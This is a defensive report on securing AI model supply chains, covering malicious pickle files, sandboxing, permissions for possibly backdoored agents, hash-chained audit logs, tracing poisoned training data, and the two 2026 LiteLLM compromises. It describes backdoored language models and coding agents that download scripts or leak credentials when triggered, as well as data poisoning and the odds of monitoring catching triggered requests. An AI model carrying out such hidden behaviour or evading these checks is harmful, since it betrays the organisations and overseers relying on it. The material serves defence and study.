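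False alarms are common too. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey "unsafe", but manual inspection found nothing malicious in any of them. In the same tests, PickleScan flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it scanned successfully. Staff who see that many false alarms may start ignoring warnings.

Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, simulates the pickle instructions without executing the risky ones. It then asks a language model whether the remaining steps look like an ordinary attempt to rebuild a model. On their own benchmark, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. This is a large improvement on the older tools, but an attacker might try to mislead the language model with text in the file.

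A scanner may also fail to reach a verdict. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on 135 families of artificial pickle and PyTorch files, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan was right about all 67 families it classified, but it reached no verdict on the other 68, including 48 of the malicious ones. ModelAudit classified every family and caught all 70 malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Many of the harmless files used custom loading instructions that a cautious scanner could reasonably flag, so the false alarm rate is probably lower in everyday use.

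A company should treat a missing or incomplete scan result as a failed check. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two of their Skops attacks to Hugging Face with the site's permission, the site labeled them "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported the format.

### A sandbox without secrets or network

A sandbox is a restricted environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. A company can open an untrusted model in a sandbox with read-only access to the model's folder, some temporary storage, and limits on memory and running time. The sandbox should have no passwords, tokens or network connection. Malicious code in the model may still run, but it will have no credentials to steal and no network connection for sending data out.

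The company can also convert a pickle file to Safetensors inside the sandbox and keep only the new file, which can't run code when someone loads it. The company still has to test the model, because malicious code in the pickle file could alter the weights during the conversion.

Strict limits are practical only if legitimate models rarely need to exceed them. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues tested this in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) by recording models' system calls. These are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. They observed about 1,600 models and listed the normal actions for each framework and stage of use. The five lists had only 4 to 21 entries each.

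They then loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and compared each file's actions with the lists. Only 23 files did anything unexpected, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Some opened a connection through which an attacker could control the computer. The method also detected all 31 attacks the researchers tested separately, including some that exploited a flaw that was not yet public.

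These results suggest that a strict sandbox would seldom break an ordinary model. They are less informative about missed attacks in the Hugging Face sample, because the researchers inspected only the flagged files. The researchers also excluded 10,815 files that needed additional software, and those might behave less predictably. Their tool only logs violations, so a company would have to add blocking. It has no defence against malware that detects the monitoring and waits.

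Some of the test attacks began only when the model made its first prediction. If a company loads a model in a sandbox and then moves it to an unrestricted server, such an attack would have the access it needs. The restrictions should therefore stay in place for as long as the model runs.

### Limiting a deployed model

A backdoor in the weights changes the model's output but doesn't run code by itself, so the damage depends on what other software does with that output. An agent's permissions matter much more than the email sorter's, because an agent can turn its output into commands, payments or messages, while the sorter only produces labels.

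| Hidden behaviour | What it needs | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Download and run a script | An outbound connection and the right to run programs | Block outbound connections |
| Send a file of credentials to an attacker | Access to the file and an outbound connection | Keep credentials out of the agent's reach |
| Transfer money | A payment tool | Set a spending limit and require a person's approval |
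| Label a dangerous email as safe | Nothing beyond the model's job | Check emails by another method too |
| Write code with a subtle flaw | Nothing beyond the model's job | Have somebody else review and test the code |

The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining data belongs in the first row. The agent's command fetches the script from a fixed web address, so the attacker can replace the script at any time without changing the model again. When the trigger is a file path, the attacker doesn't need to send the agent anything, because the path may appear in the victim's own request.

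If the agent's computer blocks outbound connections, the command downloads nothing and the attack fails. This is an inference from how the command works, not an experimental result. Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent writes the command, so their success rates would be just as high on a computer where the command could do no harm.

Many agents need some internet access, such as to install software packages. Limiting an agent to a list of permitted sites is safer than open access, but an attacker could host a malicious script on a popular site that is probably on the list. A company can instead keep approved packages on an internal server and let the agent contact only that server. Blocking network access does not stop a command from deleting local files, so the agent should work on a temporary copy of them.

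A simple formula separates the effect of these limits from the effect of removing a backdoor:

$$\text{expected loss}\approx n\times p\times d$$

Here *n* is the number of times the trigger appears, *p* is the probability that the model attempts the harmful action when it does, and *d* is the average damage per attempt. Fine-tuning, when it works, lowers *p*, while restricting permissions lowers *d*. The weaker backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' smallest coding agent still worked 7% of the time after clean training, which would mean about 70 attempts to leak credentials in 1,000 triggered tasks. None of those attempts would leak real credentials if the agent had no access to them.

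Backdoor experiments usually measure *p*. There seems to be no published study of how much narrower permissions reduce *d* in working organisations, so the case for them rests on reasoning, individual incidents and tests of particular sandboxes. Such a study would be difficult because companies rarely publish their permissions. Those that restrict them carefully probably take other precautions too, so a simple comparison of losses would overstate the effect of permissions.

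Permissions offer little protection when a model can do harm through actions its job requires. The hospital's sorter must be able to label emails safe, and a coding agent must be able to write code. The NCSC suggests surrounding a model with ordinary software that follows fixed rules. For example, the hospital could hold back every email with a program attached, even if the sorter labels it safe. The NCSC acknowledges that such rules may reduce the model's benefits. In this case, staff would have to release some legitimate attachments by hand.

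A coding agent can propose changes while a person decides whether to accept them. This separation of duties protects well against an obviously malicious command, but less well against a small flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, because the reviewer has to find it among the agent's correct work.

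## Logging and telemetry

Access controls won't stop a backdoored email sorter from labeling a dangerous message "safe", because the sorter needs permission to label messages to do its job. Its owner can only notice the mistake later and trace its source. Both tasks depend on logging that the owner set up before the events occurred.

### Three kinds of record

Lineage logs record which data, code and settings produced each model. Access and build logs record who or what read, changed or published a file. Input-output telemetry records what a deployed model received and returned.

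| Record | Fields each entry needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage log | Hashes of the dataset, base model, training code and finished model; data sources; settings and random seed; software versions; who approved the run | Which models share a poisoned dataset or base model |
| Access and build log | Time; person or program; machine; action; file, with its hash before and after; permission used; whether the system allowed the action | A change to data or weights outside the normal process |
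| Input-output telemetry | Time; request number; hashes of the model and template; settings; input; output; tool calls with their arguments; errors | Harmful behaviour, and the version that produced it |

Hashes connect the telemetry, the lineage log and the access log. Suppose the hospital finds a dangerous email that the sorter passed as safe. The telemetry entry gives the hash of the model that made the decision. The software company looks up that hash in its lineage log and finds the dataset and base model. The access log shows which accounts wrote to the dataset and whether anyone changed the weights after training. If other models used the same data, the company also knows which customers to warn.

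A missing log field can stop an investigation. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical health system investigating whether an AI note-writing assistant contributed to delays in patients' care. The investigators need to know which version and templates each clinic was using, but this information is often scattered across vendor documents, tracking tools and email threads. Software for tracking experiments already records data, settings and code but, according to Ojewale and colleagues, often omits who approved a change and why.

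Agents need more detailed telemetry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives sample log entries for an agent that sends email, including the recipient and a hash of the attachment. Without those fields, the entry for an email sending a stolen credentials file would look the same as one for an email sending a routine report. Zhao found that a draft internet standard for agents, current in September 2026, requires logs to record the requested action but not these details.

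Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. The requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the law lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. As Zhao points out, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

An intruder who can alter a model may also be able to alter the log. In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash covers both the new event, *e*ᵢ, and the previous entry's hash:

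$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,e_i)$$

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value, such as the word "GENESIS". Here is a chain of three entries, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, training job saved the weights | GENESIS | a41c |
| 2 | 09:20, administrator 3 replaced the weights | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | 09:30, release job published the model | 7be2 | c90d |

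Administrator 3 now changes "replaced" to "read" in entry 2. Anyone who recalculates that entry's hash gets, say, 1f58 instead of 7be2. If the administrator also changes the recorded hash to 1f58, the new hash doesn't match the previous hash recorded in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with another entry breaks the chain in the same way.

The calculation is fast. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, measured tens of microseconds per event for a small Python library. In 2,000 random trials, the library detected every modification, insertion, deletion and reordering. The mathematics guarantees this result, so the trials mainly show that the code works.

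### Copies outside the administrators' reach

An administrator who controls a hash-chained log can edit an entry and recalculate every hash after it, which leaves a consistent chain. Deleting the last entry also leaves a valid, shorter chain. An investigator can detect either change only by comparing the chain with a hash that the administrator couldn't alter. For this reason, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that an append-only log still requires trust in its operator if the operator controls it, and proposes anchoring such logs outside the operator's control.

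The company could send the latest hash every hour to an auditor, a customer or a public log like Sigstore's. The administrator could then rewrite only the past hour's entries without being detected. The hash can expose an edit but can't restore the original entry, so the company also needs a full copy in an account that its administrators can't change.

Another technique protects old log entries on a machine that an attacker takes over later. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits it to the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, replaces the key with its hash, and erases the old key. An intruder finds only the current key and can't compute the earlier ones from it. Someone who stored the first key elsewhere can still check every entry.

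These methods can't reveal an event that was never logged. If the administrator turns logging off, replaces the weights and turns logging on again, the chain will pass every check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging what agents do, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao treats completeness as separate from integrity and would check it by comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent doesn't write, such as a mail gateway's list of deliveries.

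The comparison between the release job's log and the release registry has to run in both directions. If the registry lists a model that the job never logged, the job's log is missing an event. If the job logged a release that the registry never received, that log entry may be false. A second log helps only with actions that pass through the system that keeps it, so the registry wouldn't record someone copying the weights to a USB stick.

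### Drift, attacks and silent backdoors

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies recommend monitoring a deployed model's performance for changes. They consider gradual change more likely to result from data drift, and abrupt, dramatic change more likely to result from an attack.

The paper's examples of drift don't fit this rule well. In one, a supplier switches a data field from miles to kilometres, which would raise every value in that field by 61% overnight without any attacker. In another, a merger changes which files employees normally open, and that could also happen in a day.

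Attacks can be gradual too. The hospital sends corrected labels back to the software company, and someone with access to the labels could add a few false corrections every week. The model's accuracy would then decline slowly, much as it does under drift.

A backdoor may have no visible effect on accuracy, because the model can behave normally when the trigger is absent. Suppose one request in a million contains the trigger, and the company could check the answers to all ten million requests. The backdoor would lower measured accuracy by 0.0001 percentage points. For a sorter that is right 95% of the time, chance would typically change measured accuracy by about 0.007 points, 70 times as much.

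Performance monitoring is still useful against poisoning that makes a model worse overall, and an abrupt change in performance is a good reason to check the access and build logs. If accuracy fell at 14:00 and someone published a new version at 13:55, the company has a specific file to investigate. It can't determine from the accuracy graph whether the person who published that version was an attacker.

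### The chance of catching a triggered request

The company can also have people review individual requests. Let *p* be the share of requests that contain a trigger, *s* the share that people review, *d* the probability that a reviewer recognises the bad behaviour, and *n* the number of requests. If reviewers choose at random and requests are independent, the chance of catching at least one attack is

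$$P=1-(1-psd)^n$$

With one trigger per million requests, a 1% review rate, perfect reviewers and ten million requests,

$$P=1-(1-10^{-6}\times 0.01\times 1)^{10^7}\approx 0.095$$

or about 10%. Around ten of the requests would contain the trigger, and all ten would probably fall outside the reviewed sample. If reviewers recognised the behaviour only half the time, as they might with a subtle flaw in code, the chance would drop to about 5%. For a 95% chance, perfect reviewers would have to read 30% of the requests, or three million.

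Automatic checks can cover every request. If a program examined all ten million requests and had a 50% chance of recognising each of the ten attacks among them, it would have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one. But if it also wrongly flagged one ordinary request in a thousand, staff would receive about 10,000 false alarms along with about five real attacks. It makes more sense to reserve human review for risky actions, such as an agent contacting an address it has never used before.

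Monitoring usually detects an attack only after some harm has occurred. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) notes that defences that check a deployed model's inputs and outputs detect a backdoor only after something has triggered it. If reviewers check 1% of requests, they would catch only 1% of the triggered ones, even if they made no mistakes and however rare the trigger was.

Measured detection times would be a better guide than this formula, but nobody seems to have published a collection of them for AI supply chain incidents. Individual reports can also measure from too late a starting point. For example, Microsoft cancelled its exposed storage token two days after Wiz reported it, which shows how quickly the company responded to an outsider's warning but not how long it would have taken to notice the problem itself.

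### From a bad output to the poisoned data

Once someone has found a bad output, the owner can try to trace it to the training examples responsible. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed an early method for image and malware classifiers. It works by elimination:

1. For each training example, estimate how the model's final layer would change if the model forgot it.
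2. Sort the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
3. Fine-tune the model to forget one cluster while keeping what it learned from the rest.
4. Try the bad input again. If the model is at least as confident in the attacker's answer as before, set the forgotten cluster aside as innocent.
5. Repeat with the remaining examples until no more can be set aside.

If *F* is the original model, *F*⁻ the model after forgetting, *x* the bad input and *y* the attacker's answer, a cluster counts as innocent when

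$$\ell(F^-(x),y)\le \ell(F(x),y)$$

The loss, *ℓ*, is lower when the model is more confident in *y*. Forgetting poison should raise it, while forgetting innocent data shouldn't.

Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 bad outputs for each. On average, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. A trace took between 2 minutes and 3.5 hours. An older approach, which estimates each example's influence separately, hadn't finished on the large ImageNet dataset after 15 days.

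These results came from favourable conditions. In the standard image backdoor tests, 10% of the training data was poisoned, whereas Souly and colleagues needed to poison only 0.00016% to backdoor their largest language model. In later tests on code-writing models, most attacks used only 20 poisoned files, and the same method missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned data.

### Tracing data in language models

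*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports those later tests and introduces a tracing method called CodeTracer. CodeTracer needs only the training files and a report of the bad code. A language model first describes what makes the code unsafe. A search program then finds the 500 training files most similar to it, and the language model judges whether each contains the same flaw.

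CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in its main tests. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost about $0.33. In one test, it flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files. Gao and colleagues round this error rate to zero, but the test had only 20 poisoned files, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. That is acceptable if the company only wants to delete suspicious files, but not if it plans to accuse the people who wrote them.

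Other methods use the model's internals. Many compare gradients, on the reasoning that a training example probably contributed to a bad output if both would push the model's weights in the same direction. The main obstacle is storage. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reports that one example's gradient takes up 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. Storing the gradients for a million examples would take 16 petabytes.

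In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compressed the gradients and calculated them only for the last four blocks of the model. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight data centre GPUs, which would cost around $24 at $3 per GPU-hour. They tested accuracy separately on two models that had been trained on insecure code and had started giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for one model but only 60.4% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

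In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues traced bad outputs to training examples by combining the model's internal state at the end of a prompt with the gradient of that state at the start of the answer. In a backdoor test, they hid 250 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 and ranked the set by similarity to a bad output. At least 99.7% of the top 250 were poisoned, while most older methods did little better than the 5% expected from guessing. In a similar test with harmful examples, tracing took about 22 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model and five hours for a 70-billion-parameter one. But every poisoned prompt in the backdoor test began with the same two letters, so an investigator who had a bad prompt could have found the poisoned examples with a text search.

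Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that the open model OLMo 2 sometimes obeyed harmful requests if they ended with a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. The model had learned this behaviour accidentally from a set of 378,341 preference pairs, some of which marked a harmful answer as better than a refusal.

One method for ranking preference-training pairs subtracts the model's internal activity on each pair's rejected answer from its activity on the accepted one. It does the same for harmful and harmless answers to the test prompts, then ranks the pairs by how closely the two differences point in the same direction. The ranking was checked by removing the top pairs and repeating the preference training. The table shows the share of harmful responses after this retraining. The share before was 7.63%.

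| Ranking method | Cost | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | $30 | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| Gradients | $320 | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Language model as judge | $500 | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |
| Random choice | None | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |

The method that used the fewest resources gave the best result, but only after removing 8% of the data. With 3,000 pairs, the methods that used more resources did better. Results from the random removals differ by up to 1.5 percentage points, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

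A larger improvement was possible because the dataset's creators had recorded which of 20 language models wrote each answer. When Xiao and Aranguri removed everything from the four models that one of their rankings implicated most often, the harmful share fell to 1.17%.

Pretraining data is much harder to trace. *STRIDE* (2026) traced it in 9.9 hours for a model with 1.38 billion parameters trained on 18 billion tokens. *LoRIF* (2026) handled models of up to 70 billion parameters, but its large tests covered only fine-tuning data.

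All these methods require the training data, which the software company doesn't have for the laboratory's model. An attacker may also have deleted the poisoned examples, as *ToxScreen* (2026) warns. If the attacker edited the weights directly, there are no poisoned examples to find, and the access log is a better place to look. Federated learning, in which many participants train a model without sharing their data, raises a similar problem. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces a bad output to participants instead of examples.

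Tracing can also implicate the wrong people. An attacker could submit a fake report to CodeTracer so that it flags innocent files, and Gao and colleagues recommend that a person screen reports first. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports their preferred claim. Before accusing a supplier, a company should therefore try more than one method and, if it can afford to, retrain without the suspect data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

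### Storage, privacy and secrets

Logs of short text requests take up little space. At 4 KB per request, ten million requests come to 40 GB. Agent logs are larger because a task may involve hundreds of steps and several files. At 1 MB per task, ten million tasks would take 10 TB. A company that wants to trace bad outputs also has to keep every version of its training data, because a hash in the lineage log can identify a dataset but can't recreate it.

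Privacy is a bigger problem for the hospital, whose telemetry would contain patients' emails. Storing only hashes of the emails would protect their contents reasonably well, but reviewers would have nothing to read. *Agent Flight Recorder* instead encrypts the contents by default and lets the owner disclose individual events to an auditor. If the hospital gives each entry its own key and chains the encrypted entries, it can later destroy the key to one patient's email, making the email unreadable without breaking the chain. The hospital still has to decide who may hold the keys, and an investigator can't examine an email whose key is gone.

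Logs can also capture passwords and access tokens, especially in commands and error messages. The logging program should remove them before it writes the entry, because deleting them from a chained log later will look like tampering.

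## The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026 as a test of the controls

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library and proxy server that lets programs send requests to over 100 language models in a common format. An organisation may store a key in it for every AI provider it uses, so an attacker who breaches LiteLLM can steal many keys at once. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* puts LiteLLM's downloads at 97 million a month, and Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that 36% of cloud environments contain it.

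In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The project strengthened its release process after the March attack, so the October attack tested many of the controls that security agencies recommend. Neither attack altered a model, so retraining would have repaired nothing. Two attacks on one project can't show how often a control works, especially since both became known because they succeeded.

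### March: a poisoned security scanner

The March attack began at another project, Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known weaknesses in software. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used one of Trivy's automated accounts to release a malicious version, 0.69.4. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version labels of the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub. A developer who requested an older version by its label could therefore still have received malicious code.

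LiteLLM's build pipeline used Trivy to scan its own code. The scanning script always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its integrity, as JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply chain attack* explains. The poisoned scanner stole credentials from the pipeline. According to an advisory reproduced by Openwall (2026), these included a token that the attackers then used to upload LiteLLM to PyPI.

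The attackers published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Both searched the user's computer for passwords, keys and cloud credentials. Version 1.82.8 did so whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) state in *Security Townhall Updates* that PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives the quarantine time as about 13:38 UTC, which would be about three hours after the first release.

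A bug in the malware exposed the attack. The malware started a new Python process, which ran the malware again and started another, until engineer Callum McMahon's computer ran out of memory. A plugin for his code editor had automatically downloaded LiteLLM six minutes after version 1.82.8 appeared, according to BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*. Without the bug, the malicious release might have stayed available for longer.

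The official Docker images were not affected because the project built them from a pinned list of dependencies (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026, *Security Update*).

The LiteLLM attack could have exposed about 125 of the roughly 2,500 organisations that later headlines, based on an archive of stolen data, attributed to it. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that the other 95% were exposed before the malicious versions reached PyPI. Those organisations probably belong to the wider campaign, which had begun with Trivy five days earlier.

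### The reforms after March

LiteLLM separated its security scans from the publishing job and replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived ones. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publisher system, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a designated automated workflow, so the project no longer has to store a permanent upload token. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that the project moved releases to a private repository, signed its images, and restricted publishing to an account tied to a particular office laptop.

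The project also hired outside auditors and started paying for vulnerability reports. In August it announced 79 security fixes in one month and a new director of security (Dholakia and Jaffer, *August Townhall Updates*). By then, the key that made the October attack possible had already become public.

### October: a key that nobody revoked

The best account of the second attack is the project's own root-cause analysis, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* by Jensen and Wang (2026). They warn that some of the project's earlier updates were wrong or incomplete. The table combines their account with the publication times from Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

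| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | The team accidentally publishes a master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. It overwrites the file but doesn't revoke the key. |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter the platform and takes a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. |
| Week of 19 October | The team relaxes its approval rule so that any two engineers can publish a release. |
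| 21 October, 11:39 | Malicious version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI. |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images appear. |
| Shortly before 13:00 | The team learns of the attack. |
| 13:23 | The PyPI release is frozen. |
| 14:20 | The team finishes removing the Docker images. |

The owner's token gave the attacker control of every LiteLLM repository on GitHub. The attacker added workflows (scripts that GitHub runs automatically) to copy the secrets available to the build pipeline, including the tokens of two more engineers.

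The attacker next tried to make the release process fetch LiteLLM's code from a different repository, but couldn't get the change approved. So they used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and made the change. They then used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. According to Help Net Security's first-day report, the attacker used a third engineer's account to delete the workflow records.

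The new version stole credentials whenever Python started and could also download further code. It searched for ordinary passwords and the AI provider keys stored in LiteLLM. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this isn't a count of victims. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the credentials gave access to. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

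Martin also reports that Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, but Ankura (2026) notes that nobody has established a link between that group and the October attack.

### Hashes and pinned versions

PyPI publishes a hash for every file it hosts. In both attacks, a user who compared the malicious download with that hash would have found a match, because PyPI calculated the hash from the file the attacker uploaded.

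A hash recorded from an earlier version would have kept the malicious file out. A company that had pinned the hash of 1.106.2, the last safe version before the October attack, would have continued to install that file. Pinning just the version number would also have worked, since both attacks added new versions and did not change existing ones. For about two and a half hours, users who requested the "latest" or even the "main-stable" Docker image received the malicious build, while users who requested an earlier image by its hash did not.

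The download figures allow a rough estimate of how many people were protected because they didn't install the newest version. The malicious PyPI release was available for about 103 minutes. At 97 million downloads a month, the usual number in that time would be

$$\frac{97{,}000{,}000}{30\times 24\times 60}\times 103\approx 231{,}000$$

The 49,000 malicious downloads are about 21% of this, so perhaps four in five downloads were of other versions. BestHub's March figure of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes gives a malicious share of nearly half. Traffic varies during the day and the counts come from different sources, so neither percentage is precise. Still, pinning or being slow to upgrade seems to have protected at least half of the downloads each time.

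Pinning could also have helped LiteLLM itself in the March attack. Pins protected its Docker images, but its scanning script did not pin Trivy. If the script had required an earlier version with a known hash, the poisoned scanner would not have run and the publishing token would not have leaked through it.

Waiting before installing a new release would have helped too. The Japanese company GMO Flatt Security makes its customers wait three days for new PyPI releases and says none of them were harmed in October, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026). Both malicious releases were gone within hours, so a one-day wait would have been enough. However, this method relies on somebody else discovering the problem during the wait.

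### Signatures and the look-alike repository

LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the October release, version 1.107.0, so the signature was valid. The release came from the project and nobody had changed it since publication, which are the two things LiteLLM said users would be able to check when it announced build provenance after the March attack.

However, the build records for the Docker image named its source as Berri-AI/litellm. The genuine repository is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. Whether a provenance check would have rejected the image depends on what the check required:

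| Requirement | Would it have rejected the image? |
|---|---|
| A valid signature from the project | No |
| A build by the project's release workflow | No, because the attacker ran the real workflow |
| A recorded source of exactly BerriAI/litellm | Yes |

A program would have to make the comparison, since a person could easily miss the hyphen. The rule also works only if the build record is accurate. The attacker had already changed the release process, and if that process filled in the source name, they could have inserted the genuine one. A record that the build service writes independently would be harder to falsify.

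Even an accurate record wouldn't have stopped every version of this attack, because the attacker could have used the owner's token to put the malicious code in the genuine repository and build the release from there. A stricter rule would also require the release to be built from a specific, reviewed commit, with the record of the review stored where the repository's owner couldn't alter it. Help Net Security mentions the look-alike name only in connection with the Docker image, so checking the name might not have helped people who installed LiteLLM from PyPI.

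Comparing the package with the public source code would have protected those users, but only if somebody had done it before they installed the package. The October package contained three files that were missing from the source published for the same version. The malicious code in March was also missing from the GitHub source, according to researchers quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. A rebuild from source would have revealed the difference in both cases, and in October a list of files would have been enough.

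LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October, and in November it switched to keyless signing with short-lived certificates, like Sigstore's. But the October attacker didn't need to steal a signing key, and a hijacked pipeline could still get a valid keyless signature.

### Permissions and approvals

In March, the scanner ran where it could read the publishing token, although it needed only to read source code and had no reason to publish a package. Separating scanning from publishing was a sensible fix, and the October attacker had to find another way in.

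The agent platform had far more access than it needed. Its agents proposed changes to code, but its GitHub token could control every repository. LiteLLM had called limiting the scope of credentials "critical" in an earlier post about the platform. The owner's token also bypassed the extra identity checks that GitHub normally requires before sensitive changes.

The attacker could not have used a narrower token to turn off the release restrictions, but that limit might not have protected the other two engineers' tokens. The attacker stole those by adding workflows to branches, or working copies of the code. A narrower token might still have allowed this, because a program usually has to upload a new branch to propose a change. The pipeline therefore also needed to withhold its secrets from unreviewed code.

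Revoking the master key at any time in the 136 days between its exposure and the attacker's first use would have closed this route. An automatic 30-day expiry would have closed it by late June, even if everyone had forgotten the key. Overwriting the file couldn't undo the leak, because someone might already have copied the key.

The approval rules stopped the attacker's first attempt to change the release process, but they failed once the attacker could use the owner's token to turn them off. The second approval for the release also failed, because the system checked only that two accounts had taken part, not whether one person controlled both.

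The usual rule, which required approval from an account tied to an office device, might have been harder to get past, but the team had relaxed it that week to publish fixes more often. Jensen and Wang believe the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token anyway, though this would have left more obvious traces in the audit log. Stopping an attacker who has the owner's token would require enforcing the device check outside GitHub, for example with a signing service that the repository's owner can't reconfigure.

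### Logs as evidence and as a suspected leak

On the day of the October attack, LiteLLM suspected that the stolen tokens had come from its own logs. It had found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, sometimes included a user's GitHub token in a response, which LiteLLM might then log. The company suspected the attacker had reached those logs through a recently patched vulnerability.

Jensen and Wang's later analysis doesn't support this theory. They trace the owner's token to the agent platform and the other two to the build pipeline. But logs can expose credentials. In a separate incident in March, LiteLLM found that one of its logging functions could record access keys in plain text, where administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them.

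The logs might also have revealed the October attack before it reached users. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) dates the secret-stealing workflows to 11 days before the malicious release. An alert for new workflows that read secrets, or for anyone turning off the release restrictions, could have given the team a chance to intervene. Jensen and Wang think the attacker used several accounts to make the activity look normal, so an alert for unusual behavior by a single account might have missed it.

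Deleting the workflow records left investigators with less evidence. A copy outside the engineers' control would have preserved those records. The team still reconstructed the main sequence of events within two days.

Detection was faster than removal. Several security companies spotted the malicious release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but the project learned of it over an hour later, and the PyPI release stayed up until 13:23. The attack began before dawn in California, and the Docker images took almost another hour to remove because the team had to wake the few people with access to that registry. Restricting access delayed the removal, and a separate emergency permission to withdraw releases, but not publish them, would have shortened the delay.
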